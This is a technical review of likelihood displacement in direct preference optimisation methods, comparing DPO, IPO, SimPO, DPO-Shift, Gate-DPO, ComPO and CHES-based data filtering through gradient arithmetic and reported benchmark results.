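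3. Subtracting ‖g_w‖² from ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ gives a weighted sum of hidden-state products, with coefficients between −2 and 2. Setting every coefficient to 1 turns it into the CHES score.

The last step is a drastic simplification. Razin and colleagues found that, on average across three models and two datasets, a little over 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive, so nearly a third of the terms may enter the score with the wrong sign. The simplification also gets the sizes of the coefficients wrong. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the prediction error is close to zero and the position hardly affects training, but CHES still gives it full weight. Stock phrases can therefore affect the score far more than they affect the update.

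The theory behind the formula also treats every hidden state as a parameter that training can move independently, although in a real network the same weights produce all of them. The theory describes only the instantaneous effect of training on a single pair.

CHES omits the tokens' own vectors, the part of the theory that explained why training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. For one-token answers, H_w and H_l are both the prompt's hidden state, so the score is zero whichever words the pair contains. The omission probably matters less for long responses, because the number of hidden-state terms grows with the product of the two lengths, while the omitted token-vector term involves only the first token at which the responses differ.

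Scoring each pair separately also misses interactions between pairs. In an analysis of one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show two ways in which training on prompt A can lower the probability of the preferred token on prompt B. The first is a contradiction, where B's preferred token is A's rejected token. The second can occur without a contradiction, if A's preferred token is already more likely than A's rejected token on prompt B. Training on A can then take probability from B's preferred token, even though that token appears nowhere in A's pair. Both results assume that the prompts' hidden states have a positive inner product, which was true of every pair of prompts in the question set they checked. Removing high-scoring pairs does not directly address either problem.

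### Response length

The raw score follows response length closely. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive, so almost every additional token in the rejected response raises the score. If all the inner products were equal, the score would be proportional to

n_w × (n_l − n_w)

where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. It would be positive whenever the rejected response was longer, regardless of content. The third row of the table shows the effect. Two additional tokens lift a dissimilar response from −5 to 3, level with the similar one.

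The highest- and lowest-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback fit this pattern. One of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B contains two tutorials on braiding hair, of which the preferred one has 268 tokens and the rejected one has 564. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B contains a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token placeholder with no recipe.

A filter based on the raw score would therefore leave a dataset in which the longer answer usually wins, and DPO on that dataset could teach the model to be long-winded. To avoid a length bias, Razin and colleagues replace the sums with averages when they filter:

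length-normalised CHES = ⟨H_w/n_w, H_l/n_l⟩ − ‖H_w/n_w‖²

In the table, this puts the four-token response at −0.875, close to its two-token version and well below the similar response.

However, length probably also causes displacement. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient, which makes the gradient condition harder to satisfy. Normalising the score removes an unwanted bias from the filtered data, but it may also make the score less predictive.

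### Testing the score on ordinary preference data

Razin and colleagues tested whether CHES identifies the pairs responsible for displacement, using 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human-judged pairs from AlpacaFarm, another dataset of instructions. For each of three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B), they ranked the pairs by raw CHES score and took 512 pairs at each of five points: the lowest scores, the 25th percentile, the median, the 75th percentile and the highest scores.

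They then ran one epoch of DPO on each subset separately, with β at 0.1, and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's preferred responses changed. They repeated each run three times. For comparison, they built subsets in the same way from two other rankings, one by normalised edit distance and one by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states.

On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking of five subsets exactly matched their ranking by displacement for every model tested. Preferred responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring subset and more likely in the lowest-scoring one. A measure unrelated to displacement would have a 1 in 120 chance of ordering five subsets correctly. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

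The other two rankings, by edit distance and by last-state similarity, failed to identify the pairs that cause likelihood displacement. The preferred responses became more likely at almost every percentile of either measure, and the few decreases were small. Subsets chosen by these measures presumably mixed high-CHES and low-CHES pairs, whose effects partly cancelled when averaged.

The last-hidden-state measure also uses the model's own representations, so its failure shows that using them is not enough to identify the pairs to filter out. The measure takes only one position from each response, while the theory involves every pair of positions. It also does not subtract a term for the preferred response, so a large inner product may mean only that both hidden-state vectors are long.

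The experiment does not show how much of the score's success comes from length. Raw CHES closely follows the difference in length between responses, so that difference was the first rival measure to try, but it was not one of the two tested. The result also applies to the raw score, whereas the filter uses the normalised one, so the most direct evidence is for a version of CHES that is poorly suited to filtering. Each run lasted only 16 steps, which is appropriate for testing a theory about the immediate effect of training but gives weaker evidence about a full run on mixed data.

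### Reconciling the results on edit distance

Pal and colleagues' observation and the percentile test can both be right. Controlled experiments can use pairs of responses that differ by a single token. Ordinary chat data contain few such pairs, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found little shared wording between answers from the different models they compared. Even the closest pairs in such data may differ in most of their wording, in which case the ranking covers only a narrow range of large distances.

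Edit distance also ignores where the difference lies. Two ten-token responses that differ in one token have a normalised distance of 0.1, wherever that token is. If they differ in the last token, the first nine have identical contexts, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on them cancel exactly. Only the last token affects the update, and CHES is zero. If they differ in the first token, the nine shared tokens that follow have slightly different contexts, and Yuan and colleagues predict that the preferred response's likelihood falls in this situation.

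Edit distance also doesn't capture meaning. Two refusals can share few words while the model represents them almost identically. A small edit distance is a reasonable warning sign in data made of near-copies, such as corrected solutions to maths problems, but a large one doesn't mean the pair is safe to train on.

### What filtering throws away

Razin and colleagues tested filtering only on refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised scores, which is about 18 of 370 pairs by their description of the data. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Even with the 5 per cent filter, the preferred responses lost log-probability during training, though less than without filtering.

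"Unintentional Unalignment" leaves open whether filtering improves ordinary instruction-following. The case for filtering is weaker there because displacement is often benign and the discarded pairs may be useful. For example, one of the ten highest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs for Llama-3-8B concerns the price of two birdhouses. The preferred response works out the correct answer, $32, in 210 tokens, while the rejected one uses 425 tokens to set up proportions that don't help solve the problem. A raw CHES filter would discard this pair among the first, although a maths dataset should teach the distinction between these two responses.

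D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that lightly revised answers made the most useful pairs. Similarity makes a pair more informative but, under some conditions, more likely to cause displacement.

Using the CHES score to build the pairs, rather than to filter them afterwards, would lose fewer prompts. Dataset makers who have several candidate answers to a prompt can choose a preferred and a rejected response that form a low-scoring pair. Razin and colleagues suggest this as future work. The method preserves coverage of topics, but it still favours coarse distinctions over fine ones.

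### Selecting pairs with a small reward gap

Some methods for choosing preference data do nearly the opposite of a similarity filter. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs that are hardest for a trained model to separate. They compute each pair's implicit reward gap, which is β times the margin, from a DPO-trained model and its reference model. They then train a different model on the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps. Negative gaps count as the smallest, so pairs that the first model ranks the wrong way round are chosen first.

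The DPO gradient formula does not establish that pairs with a small gap produce a strong learning signal. Their argument that it does rests on the weight in the gradient, which is largest when the margin is small. But that margin is measured under the model in training and is zero for every pair at the start, so all pairs begin with the same weight. The size of the update also depends on the length of g_w − g_l, which is small when the two gradients are alike. The gap may still be a good indicator of which pairs are useful for training.

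Qi and colleagues tested the method by running DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after SFT. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for four preference datasets. The model scored 2.57 per cent before DPO. SDPO, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead selects pairs that have a large margin and on which a reward model is fairly certain.

| Training data | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
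|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 17.84 | 18.13 | 18.44 | 18.74 |
| Random 10% | 16.58 | 19.60 | 17.53 | 18.57 |
| 10% with the smallest gaps | 17.92 | 20.56 | 18.41 | 19.85 |
| 10% chosen by SDPO | 16.58 | 17.46 | 16.69 | 18.09 |

Training on pairs with small gaps scored about one point higher than training on a random tenth of the pairs on all four datasets. That difference is roughly the sampling error of a single score on 805 prompts, but its consistency across datasets makes chance a less likely explanation. SDPO, which favours clear-cut pairs and so is more like a similarity filter, never beat random selection.

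As the random rows show, discarding nine-tenths of the data at random lowered the win rate by at most 1.3 points, and raised it on Skywork. For general chat, then, losing data does little harm, and any harm from a filter depends mainly on which pairs it removes.

Filtering can harm narrower skills more. Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. A model trained on all of Skywork judged 83.5 per cent of reasoning comparisons correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent for one trained on the tenth with the smallest gaps and 63.4 per cent for one trained on a random tenth. On SHP, overall accuracy was 70.6 per cent with a tenth of the data but 62.8 per cent with a twentieth. These results can't show displacement in DPO, but they suggest that keeping only 5 per cent of a general dataset would be risky.

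Qi and colleagues' selection by reward gap conflicts only partly with CHES filtering. A small gap means that training has shifted the log-probabilities of the two responses by similar amounts, or in favour of the rejected one, while a high CHES score means that their hidden states align unfavourably in the model before preference training. A mislabelled pair of very different answers can therefore have a strongly negative gap and a low CHES score. The two rankings also treat length differently. Normalising the gap by length in Qi and colleagues' selection lowered a reward model's accuracy from 75.9 to 74.2 per cent.

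Their evaluation measured win rates and reward-model accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the preferred responses became less likely. The selected pairs could cause more displacement and still improve the win rate. Computing both scores on one dataset, and tracking log-probabilities during training, would test how much the two approaches conflict.

### Keeping close pairs but training on them differently

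Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering discards useful comparisons along with harmful updates. Their method, comparison-based preference optimisation (ComPO), first trains the model on clear pairs with a standard method such as DPO. It then refines the model on pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, without computing the gradient of a preference loss on those pairs.

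A ComPO update works as follows.

1. Make many small random changes to the model's parameters. In practice, Chen and colleagues change only the output layer.
2. For each change, check whether the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected response less likely. The answer is a single yes or no.
3. Combine the random changes according to these answers to estimate a direction of improvement, set its smallest entries to zero, and take a step.

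The second step distinguishes the method from DPO because it favours changes that move each response's likelihood in the intended direction, not just those that widen the margin.

The gradients used in earlier sections (‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9, inner product 5) illustrate the difference. They are about 34 degrees apart, and about 9 per cent of random changes pass both checks. For a step of length 1, the average direction of those changes raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 0.58 and lowers that of the rejected one by 0.87. A DPO step of the same length lowers them by 0.58 and 2.31 respectively. The margin grows by 1.44 with ComPO instead of 1.73 with DPO, a modest reduction given that the preferred response becomes more likely instead of less.

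By the same geometry, the share of changes that pass shrinks as the angle between the gradients narrows, and is about 2 per cent at a cosine of 0.99. The method is meant for the closest pairs, but these yield the fewest useful answers per trial. Changing only the output layer should reduce the computation each trial needs, because the hidden states stay the same and the model can reuse them.

Chen and colleagues prove that the basic version converges if the underlying objective is smooth, most of its gradient is concentrated in a few parameters, and the yes-or-no answers are compatible with that objective. The proof depends heavily on the last assumption, which can't be checked because no one can write down the true objective of alignment. An online version also samples unlabelled responses from the current model to estimate how far that model has moved from the reference model, and adjusts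 the step size accordingly. Its preference labels still come from the fixed dataset.

Chen and colleagues report improvements over existing direct alignment methods, including higher length-controlled win rates, in experiments with Mistral, Llama, Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. They describe their likelihood measurements on individual pairs as "consistent with mitigating likelihood displacement", which is suitably cautious. Win rates alone couldn't establish that displacement was mitigated, because a second round of training on additional pairs might improve them anyway.

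ComPO's rule for sorting pairs also differs from CHES. Responses of very different lengths usually have very different log-probabilities. Unless the rule adjusts for length, a pair with a long rejected response can therefore count as clear and go to DPO despite a high raw CHES score. The two checks concern only the responses in the pair, so, like DPOP's penalty, they don't control where the lost probability goes.

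## Do IPO and SimPO prevent likelihood displacement?

Filtering and ComPO first sort the preference pairs, while other methods train on every pair but replace the DPO loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to prevent a form of overfitting. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed simple preference optimisation in *SimPO* to match the training objective to the way models generate text. Neither loss rules out likelihood displacement, because each depends only on a difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. But IPO can limit how far the preferred response's probability falls, and SimPO can prevent this fall on some pairs.

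### The overfitting that IPO addresses

If one response beats another in every comparison, the difference between their rewards in the Bradley–Terry model must be infinite. The best model for such a reward never produces the losing response, however heavily the objective penalises distance from the reference model. Azar and colleagues write τ (tau) for the strength of that penalty, which is β in DPO.

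Win rates of 100 per cent are common because datasets often have only one judgement per pair. Even if 80 per cent of people would prefer a certain answer, a single judgement gives a win rate of either 100 per cent or zero. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so training has no natural stopping point. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is less prone to this because its separate reward model fits the comparisons imperfectly, which keeps the rewards finite.

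They trace the problem to the log-odds of winning, which the Bradley–Terry model in effect maximises and which have no upper limit. In log-odds, raising a win rate from 99 to 99.7 per cent is worth about as much as raising it from 50 to 75. IPO uses the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1, and maximises

average chance of beating a response from the dataset − τ × KL divergence of the model from the reference model

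*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) still describes IPO as a way to reduce overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

Under the best model for this objective, the margin between any two responses equals the difference between their win rates, divided by τ. The true win rates are unknown, so Azar and colleagues substitute the recorded label. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the margin's target is 1/τ. With the order reversed, the label is 0 and the target is zero. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from constants,

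IPO loss = (margin − 1/(2τ))²

The target is therefore finite, and it gets smaller as the penalty gets stronger.

With two possible responses that the reference model considers equally likely, DPO raises the preferred response's probability to 1 for every τ. IPO raises it to σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.99 when τ is 0.1. Azar and colleagues also trained models with three possible responses for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. When one response beat both others, DPO always converged to that response alone, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when τ was large.

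These tests support the claim about overfitting but couldn't have revealed displacement. Each response had its own adjustable score, so a training step on one pair always made that pair's preferred response more likely. Displacement depends on responses sharing parameters, as they do in language models, which Azar and colleagues left to future work.

### Why a bounded margin does not fix either likelihood

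In the two-outcome example, the margin is 30 in both outcomes, so IPO can't distinguish them at any τ.

| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO loss with τ = 0.1 (target 5) | 25 | 625 | 625 |
| IPO loss with τ = 0.01 (target 50) | 2,500 | 400 | 400 |

With the smaller target, IPO penalises both outcomes for overshooting. But its loss would be zero if the preferred response had lost 100 units of log-probability and the rejected one 105. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also criticises IPO for keeping the ratio of the two probabilities near its reference value, but not the probabilities themselves.

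Azar and colleagues effectively prove this in an appendix. They consider three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, and a dataset that compares only two of them. The table uses their result with τ = 0.5, which makes the target 1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Not in the data | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| One solution | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.333 | 0 |
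| Another solution | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0 |

Both solutions, like infinitely many others, have the required ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. In the last row, the preferred response has lost more than three-quarters of its probability to a response that nobody judged and that could be harmful.

Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the data cover every response the reference model could produce. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives an explicit formula for the solution under a similar assumption, that the sampler gives every response a nonzero probability. No preference dataset covers every possible response to a prompt, so neither result rules out displacement in a language model.

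### How far IPO can limit the fall

An IPO step moves the parameters in proportion to

2 × (1/(2τ) − margin) × (g_w − g_l)

Below the target, the first two factors are positive, so the step has the same direction as DPO's. The gradient condition is also the same, and if a pair fails it, the preferred response's likelihood falls under both losses. With plain gradient descent, small steps and a single pair, the two losses take the model along the same path, but they differ in how fast the model moves and whether it stops.

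Stopping at a target margin can still be useful. With the gradients from the earlier example (‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9, inner product 5), the preferred response loses one unit for every three units of margin. IPO with τ = 0.1 would stop after the preferred response had lost about 1.7 units, compared with 10 in outcome A. If other pairs or a large step pushed the margin past the target, the next IPO step on this pair would reverse direction and recover some of the loss. DPO would keep widening the margin, though more and more slowly. This difference should matter most when training passes over a small dataset many times.

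But a small target can leave some pairs in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that IPO trains the model towards the reference model's log-probability gap plus 1/(2τ). If the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 8 units below the rejected one's, a target of 5 leaves it 3 units below even when the loss is zero. Getting every pair in the right order requires a target larger than the largest gap by which the reference model favours a rejected response, and a larger target also allows more displacement. With τ at 0.01, the log-probability of the preferred response in the example would fall by about 17 units before training stopped.

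The meaning of τ also depends on the software. According to Yuan and colleagues, the widely used TRL library averages log-probabilities over tokens in its version of IPO, and IPO's inventors later said this works better. A target of 5 then means 5 units per token, or 250 for a pair of 50-token responses. The average margin in outcomes A and B is only 0.6 per token, so at that setting IPO would stop widening the margin far too late to limit the fall.

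Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments in a language model with IPO in place of DPO. As with DPO, the preferred token lost probability, and tokens of opposite meaning could gain it. Their theory predicts this because it covers any smooth, convex loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities and initially decreases as that difference grows. IPO meets these conditions, and its loss initially decreases because the margin starts at zero, below the target.

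Stopping early is not necessarily safe either. In the OLMo-1B runs that trained the model to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" was still gaining the most probability on average at step 25 under IPO, but no longer under DPO. Perhaps IPO was moving more slowly along a similar path, or had nearly reached its target margin. If it had nearly reached its target, the limit on the margin held the model at a point where "Yes", the opposite answer, was still gaining. So IPO stops margins from growing without end, but it doesn't prevent the first part of the fall in likelihood, which was the more dangerous part in these experiments.

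### How SimPO works

The SimPO loss for one pair is

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × [log π(y_w)/n_w − log π(y_l)/n_l] − γ)

where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses and γ (gamma) is a target for the scaled gap. The loss contains no reference model. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, this cut running time by roughly 20 per cent and peak memory by about 10 per cent compared with a standard implementation of DPO.

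SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as its reward because this approximates what guides a model when it generates text. DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, which doesn't guarantee that it is more likely than the rejected response. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's reward, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO removes this mismatch by training on the average directly.

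It does not remove the under-specification. In the two-outcome example, the preferred response has an average log-probability per token of −1.2 in outcome A and −1.0 in outcome B, and the rejected one has −1.84 and −1.64. The gap is 0.64 in both cases. With the typical settings β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss falls from 1.26 under the reference model to 0.56 in either outcome.

SimPO and IPO both set a target for the gap between the two responses, but only IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond γ, so its push to widen the gap weakens but doesn't stop. In outcomes A and B, that push is still about 60 per cent as strong as at the start of training, whereas DPO's is down to about a tenth. Setting γ to zero would halve SimPO's push in these outcomes. A larger γ therefore pushes the responses apart more strongly, which further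 lowers the preferred response's probability on pairs that fail the gradient condition.

### What length normalisation changes

Dividing by length changes the direction of the training step, which becomes proportional to g_w/n_w − g_l/n_l. Taking the inner product with g_w, as before, shows that the preferred response becomes more likely if

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ < (n_l/n_w) × ‖g_w‖²

The upper limit on the inner product is DPO's limit multiplied by the ratio of the rejected response's length to the preferred one's. For the rejected response to become less likely, the inner product must also be smaller than (n_w/n_l) × ‖g_l‖².

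In the earlier example, the pair fails the condition under DPO because the inner product of 5 exceeds ‖g_w‖², which is 4. If the rejected response is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, SimPO raises the limit on the inner product from 4 to 6, and the preferred response becomes more likely. The limit for the rejected response falls from 9 to 6, so it still becomes less likely. Both responses move in the intended direction for any length ratio between 1.25 and 1.8. Above 1.8, both become more likely.

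SimPO's length normalisation helps when response length contributes to displacement. A longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient, and dividing by length offsets this. When the preferred response is longer, SimPO tightens the limit instead, though such pairs are usually further from the limit under DPO.

If the two responses have equal lengths, the ratio is 1 and SimPO has the same gradient condition as DPO. Examples include two solutions to a maths problem that differ in one digit, and two refusals of similar length. SimPO thus reduces displacement caused by a longer rejected response, but not displacement caused by similarity between the responses.

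### Measured likelihoods

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Under both SimPO and the length-averaged form of IPO, the average log-probability per token fell for both preferred and rejected responses. Preferred responses consistently became more likely under CPO, DPOP and SLiC, which all include an explicit correction for the preferred response. These results come from only one dataset, but they are direct evidence that neither length averaging nor a target margin is enough to prevent likelihood displacement.

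Meng and colleagues varied γ on a Mistral model and found that larger values made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly but gave preferred responses a lower average log-probability. As γ increased, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell, and the model could eventually degenerate. They suggest a trade-off between learning the ranking and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated. This comparison is between SimPO runs, so it doesn't show how far the likelihood fell from its starting value, but it confirms that pushing harder to separate the responses leaves the preferred one less probable.

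### Chat and mathematics results

Meng and colleagues compared the losses in four settings. In the two "base" settings, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback. In the two "instruct" settings, they started from released chat models and built new preference pairs by sampling five answers per prompt and using a reward model to pick the best and worst. They tuned the learning rate and the loss's constants for every method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

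| | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 4 to 6 points in every setting, which is roughly two to four standard errors. IPO did worse than DPO each time, even though the search over τ included target margins from 0.5 to 50. Bounding the margin therefore did not help on this benchmark.

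Most of SimPO's advantage seems to depend on length normalisation. Without it, the win rate in the Mistral base setting dropped from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. With γ at zero, the win rate dropped to 16.8 per cent in the base setting, but only from 32.1 to 30.9 per cent in the Mistral instruct setting. Within limits, a higher γ improved chat quality while making the preferred responses less likely, as one would expect if displacement on general chat data is mostly benign.

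On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, however, SimPO lowered accuracy in all four settings, by between 5 and 18 points. Meng and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch in prompt format. They also suggest that the loss may widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses without making the preferred ones more likely, which matters most when a single token decides whether an answer is right. They propose adding a correction like DPOP's.

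They later tried SimPO with an SFT term on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs ranked by a stronger reward model. Plain SimPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.7 to 55.7 per cent. With the SFT term, accuracy was 64.1 per cent, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Scores with the SFT term were about three points lower than with plain SimPO on both ARC and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but still higher than the starting model's.

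The recovery is consistent with the displacement explanation but doesn't establish it, because the comparison includes no log-probabilities. The preferred responses were also the model's own samples, so the SFT term could have restored some of the model's arithmetic ability simply by pulling the model back towards its original behaviour.

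## Do losses designed to resist displacement succeed?

When the two responses in a pair are the same length, IPO and SimPO give the same relative weight as DPO to raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's. Several newer losses target displacement directly. Some put less weight on lowering the rejected response's probability, while others change the form of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

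### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between zero and one:

DPO-Shift loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred response − f × log-ratio of rejected response])

Their reason is that the two responses in a pair are often alike. In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses are the single word "Female".

A training step now moves the parameters in proportion to g_w − f × g_l, which gives

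change in log π(y_w) ∝ ‖g_w‖² − f × ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

change in log π(y_l) ∝ ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − f × ‖g_l‖²

The preferred response becomes more likely if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is smaller than ‖g_w‖²/f, so a factor of 0.8 raises DPO's limit by a quarter. The price is a smaller margin. Subtracting the second line from the first and comparing the result with DPO's shows that each step gains

(1 − f) × ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ for the preferred response's log-probability

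and gives up

(1 − f) × (‖g_l‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩) of margin

Yang and colleagues prove both formulas. They hold when the two losses put the same weight on the step, as they do at the start of training. The table shows their results for the earlier example, where ‖g_w‖² was 4, ‖g_l‖² was 9 and the inner product was 5.

| Factor f | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
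| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The preferred response still becomes less likely at a factor of 0.95, and the rejected response becomes more likely at a factor of 0.5. On this pair, only factors between 0.56 and 0.8 make the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely.

The step can also be written as (g_w − g_l) + (1 − f) × g_l, which is a DPO step plus a small SFT step on the rejected response. The SFT step also helps the preferred response when the two gradients point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues computed the inner product of the gradients for held-out UltraFeedback pairs, using a Llama 3-8B model after SFT, and found that it was positive for 71.4 per cent of them. On the rest, weakening the downward push on the rejected response makes the preferred response do worse than under DPO, or at best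 the same. A factor above one would suit those pairs, and Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the factor for each pair as future work.

Using a factor f above one on the whole dataset is dangerous. When Yang and colleagues set f to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. This happened because a factor above one rewards the model without limit for lowering both log-ratios together. If both fall by the same amount D, the bracket in the loss changes by (f − 1) × D. The change is zero in DPO, where f is 1, and a factor below one penalises the shared fall.

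### How much margin is worth giving up

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and on a second dataset, Capybara. They tried ten fixed factors from 0.5 to 0.95 and six schedules that raised the factor to 1 or lowered it from 1. With smaller factors, the preferred responses in held-out pairs were more likely, but fewer pairs had a positive margin. Even at 0.99, the preferred responses were visibly more likely than under DPO, with almost no loss in ranking.

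Even a factor of 0.95 had a large effect on likelihood. Perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, was 4.5 on held-out preferred responses, compared with 19.0 under DPO, so a typical token in those responses was about four times as likely. The gradient condition alone would not predict this, because a factor of 0.95 raises its limit by only 5 per cent. Perhaps the extra push on the rejected response adds up over thousands of pairs, since it always favours text like that in the dataset, while the differences g_w − g_l partly cancel.

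Quality improved much less. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that a GPT-4 model marks out of 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Of the 16 settings, seven beat DPO on Llama, three beat it on Qwen, and only two beat it on both. The best setting for Llama, a fixed 0.9, scored below DPO on Qwen. Picking the best of 16 runs on an 80-question test will usually produce some improvement by chance, so these scores are better evidence that the method matches DPO than that it beats it. They do show that a small factor lowers quality, as expected from the trade-off.

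DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO, where versions with factors near one won consistently. However, the judge, a compressed Llama 3.3 model, had to consider how close each response came to the dataset's reference answer. This favours whichever model stays closer to the preferred responses, which DPO-Shift is designed to do. Yang and colleagues compared DPO-Shift with plain DPO but not with other remedies.

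### Gradient-Gated DPO

A single factor treats every pair alike at a given moment. Mouiche and Bahi argue that pushing down a rejected response does harm mainly once that response is already very unlikely, which is the situation that causes the squeezing effect. Their loss, Gate-DPO, therefore replaces f with a gate that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

gate = σ(α × [s − τ])

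The statistic s measures the probability the model still assigns to the rejected response. One version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the other uses their 10th percentile, which picks up a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide. The threshold τ sets where the gate is half closed, and α sets how abruptly it closes. Gradients are computed with the gate held constant, so they don't push the model to lower the loss by changing the gate.

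The gate enters the gradient condition just as f does, raising the limit on the inner product to ‖g_w‖² divided by the gate. As the gate closes, it also slows the growth of the scaled margin. The weight on the whole step therefore shrinks more slowly, and the upward push on the preferred response lasts longer. When Pythia-410M was trained on the Anthropic-HH dialogues, that weight fell by 43.5 per cent over the measured part of training under DPO and by about 25 per cent with either gate.

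In the two-outcome example, the gate would act late. With the default settings for the geometric mean (τ = 0.10, α = 50), it is fully open at the start and still at 0.95 in outcome A, where the rejected response has lost 40 units. If the gradients stayed constant, the preferred response would lose about 11 units before the gate reached 0.8 and stopped the decline. The preferred response would then recover, while the rejected response would level off at a gate value of 5/9. So Gate-DPO does little in the first few steps, when answers of opposite meaning gained the most probability in Razin and colleagues' experiments. It should act sooner on responses that have a low probability from the start, as text the model did not write often does.

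Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate on Pythia-410M, Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, using both Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations. The largest change was for Pythia on UltraFeedback, from −7.33 under DPO to +11.82 with the gate. On LLaMA-7B, DPO caused little or no displacement, with changes of −0.06 on one dataset and +1.13 on the other.

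They also reran several earlier remedies on Pythia-410M with 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, which makes theirs one of the few direct comparisons. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model.

| Loss | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
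| Gate-DPO (geometric mean) | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO (10th percentile) | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here, whereas its inventors' own test showed a fourfold difference per token. This version of DPO-Shift varied the factor with training progress, so the result is weak evidence about a small fixed factor. Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy, SFT on both responses before DPO, did not help the preferred responses either, which lost 12.20. Cal-DPO, which has no gate, came close to Gate-DPO's result.

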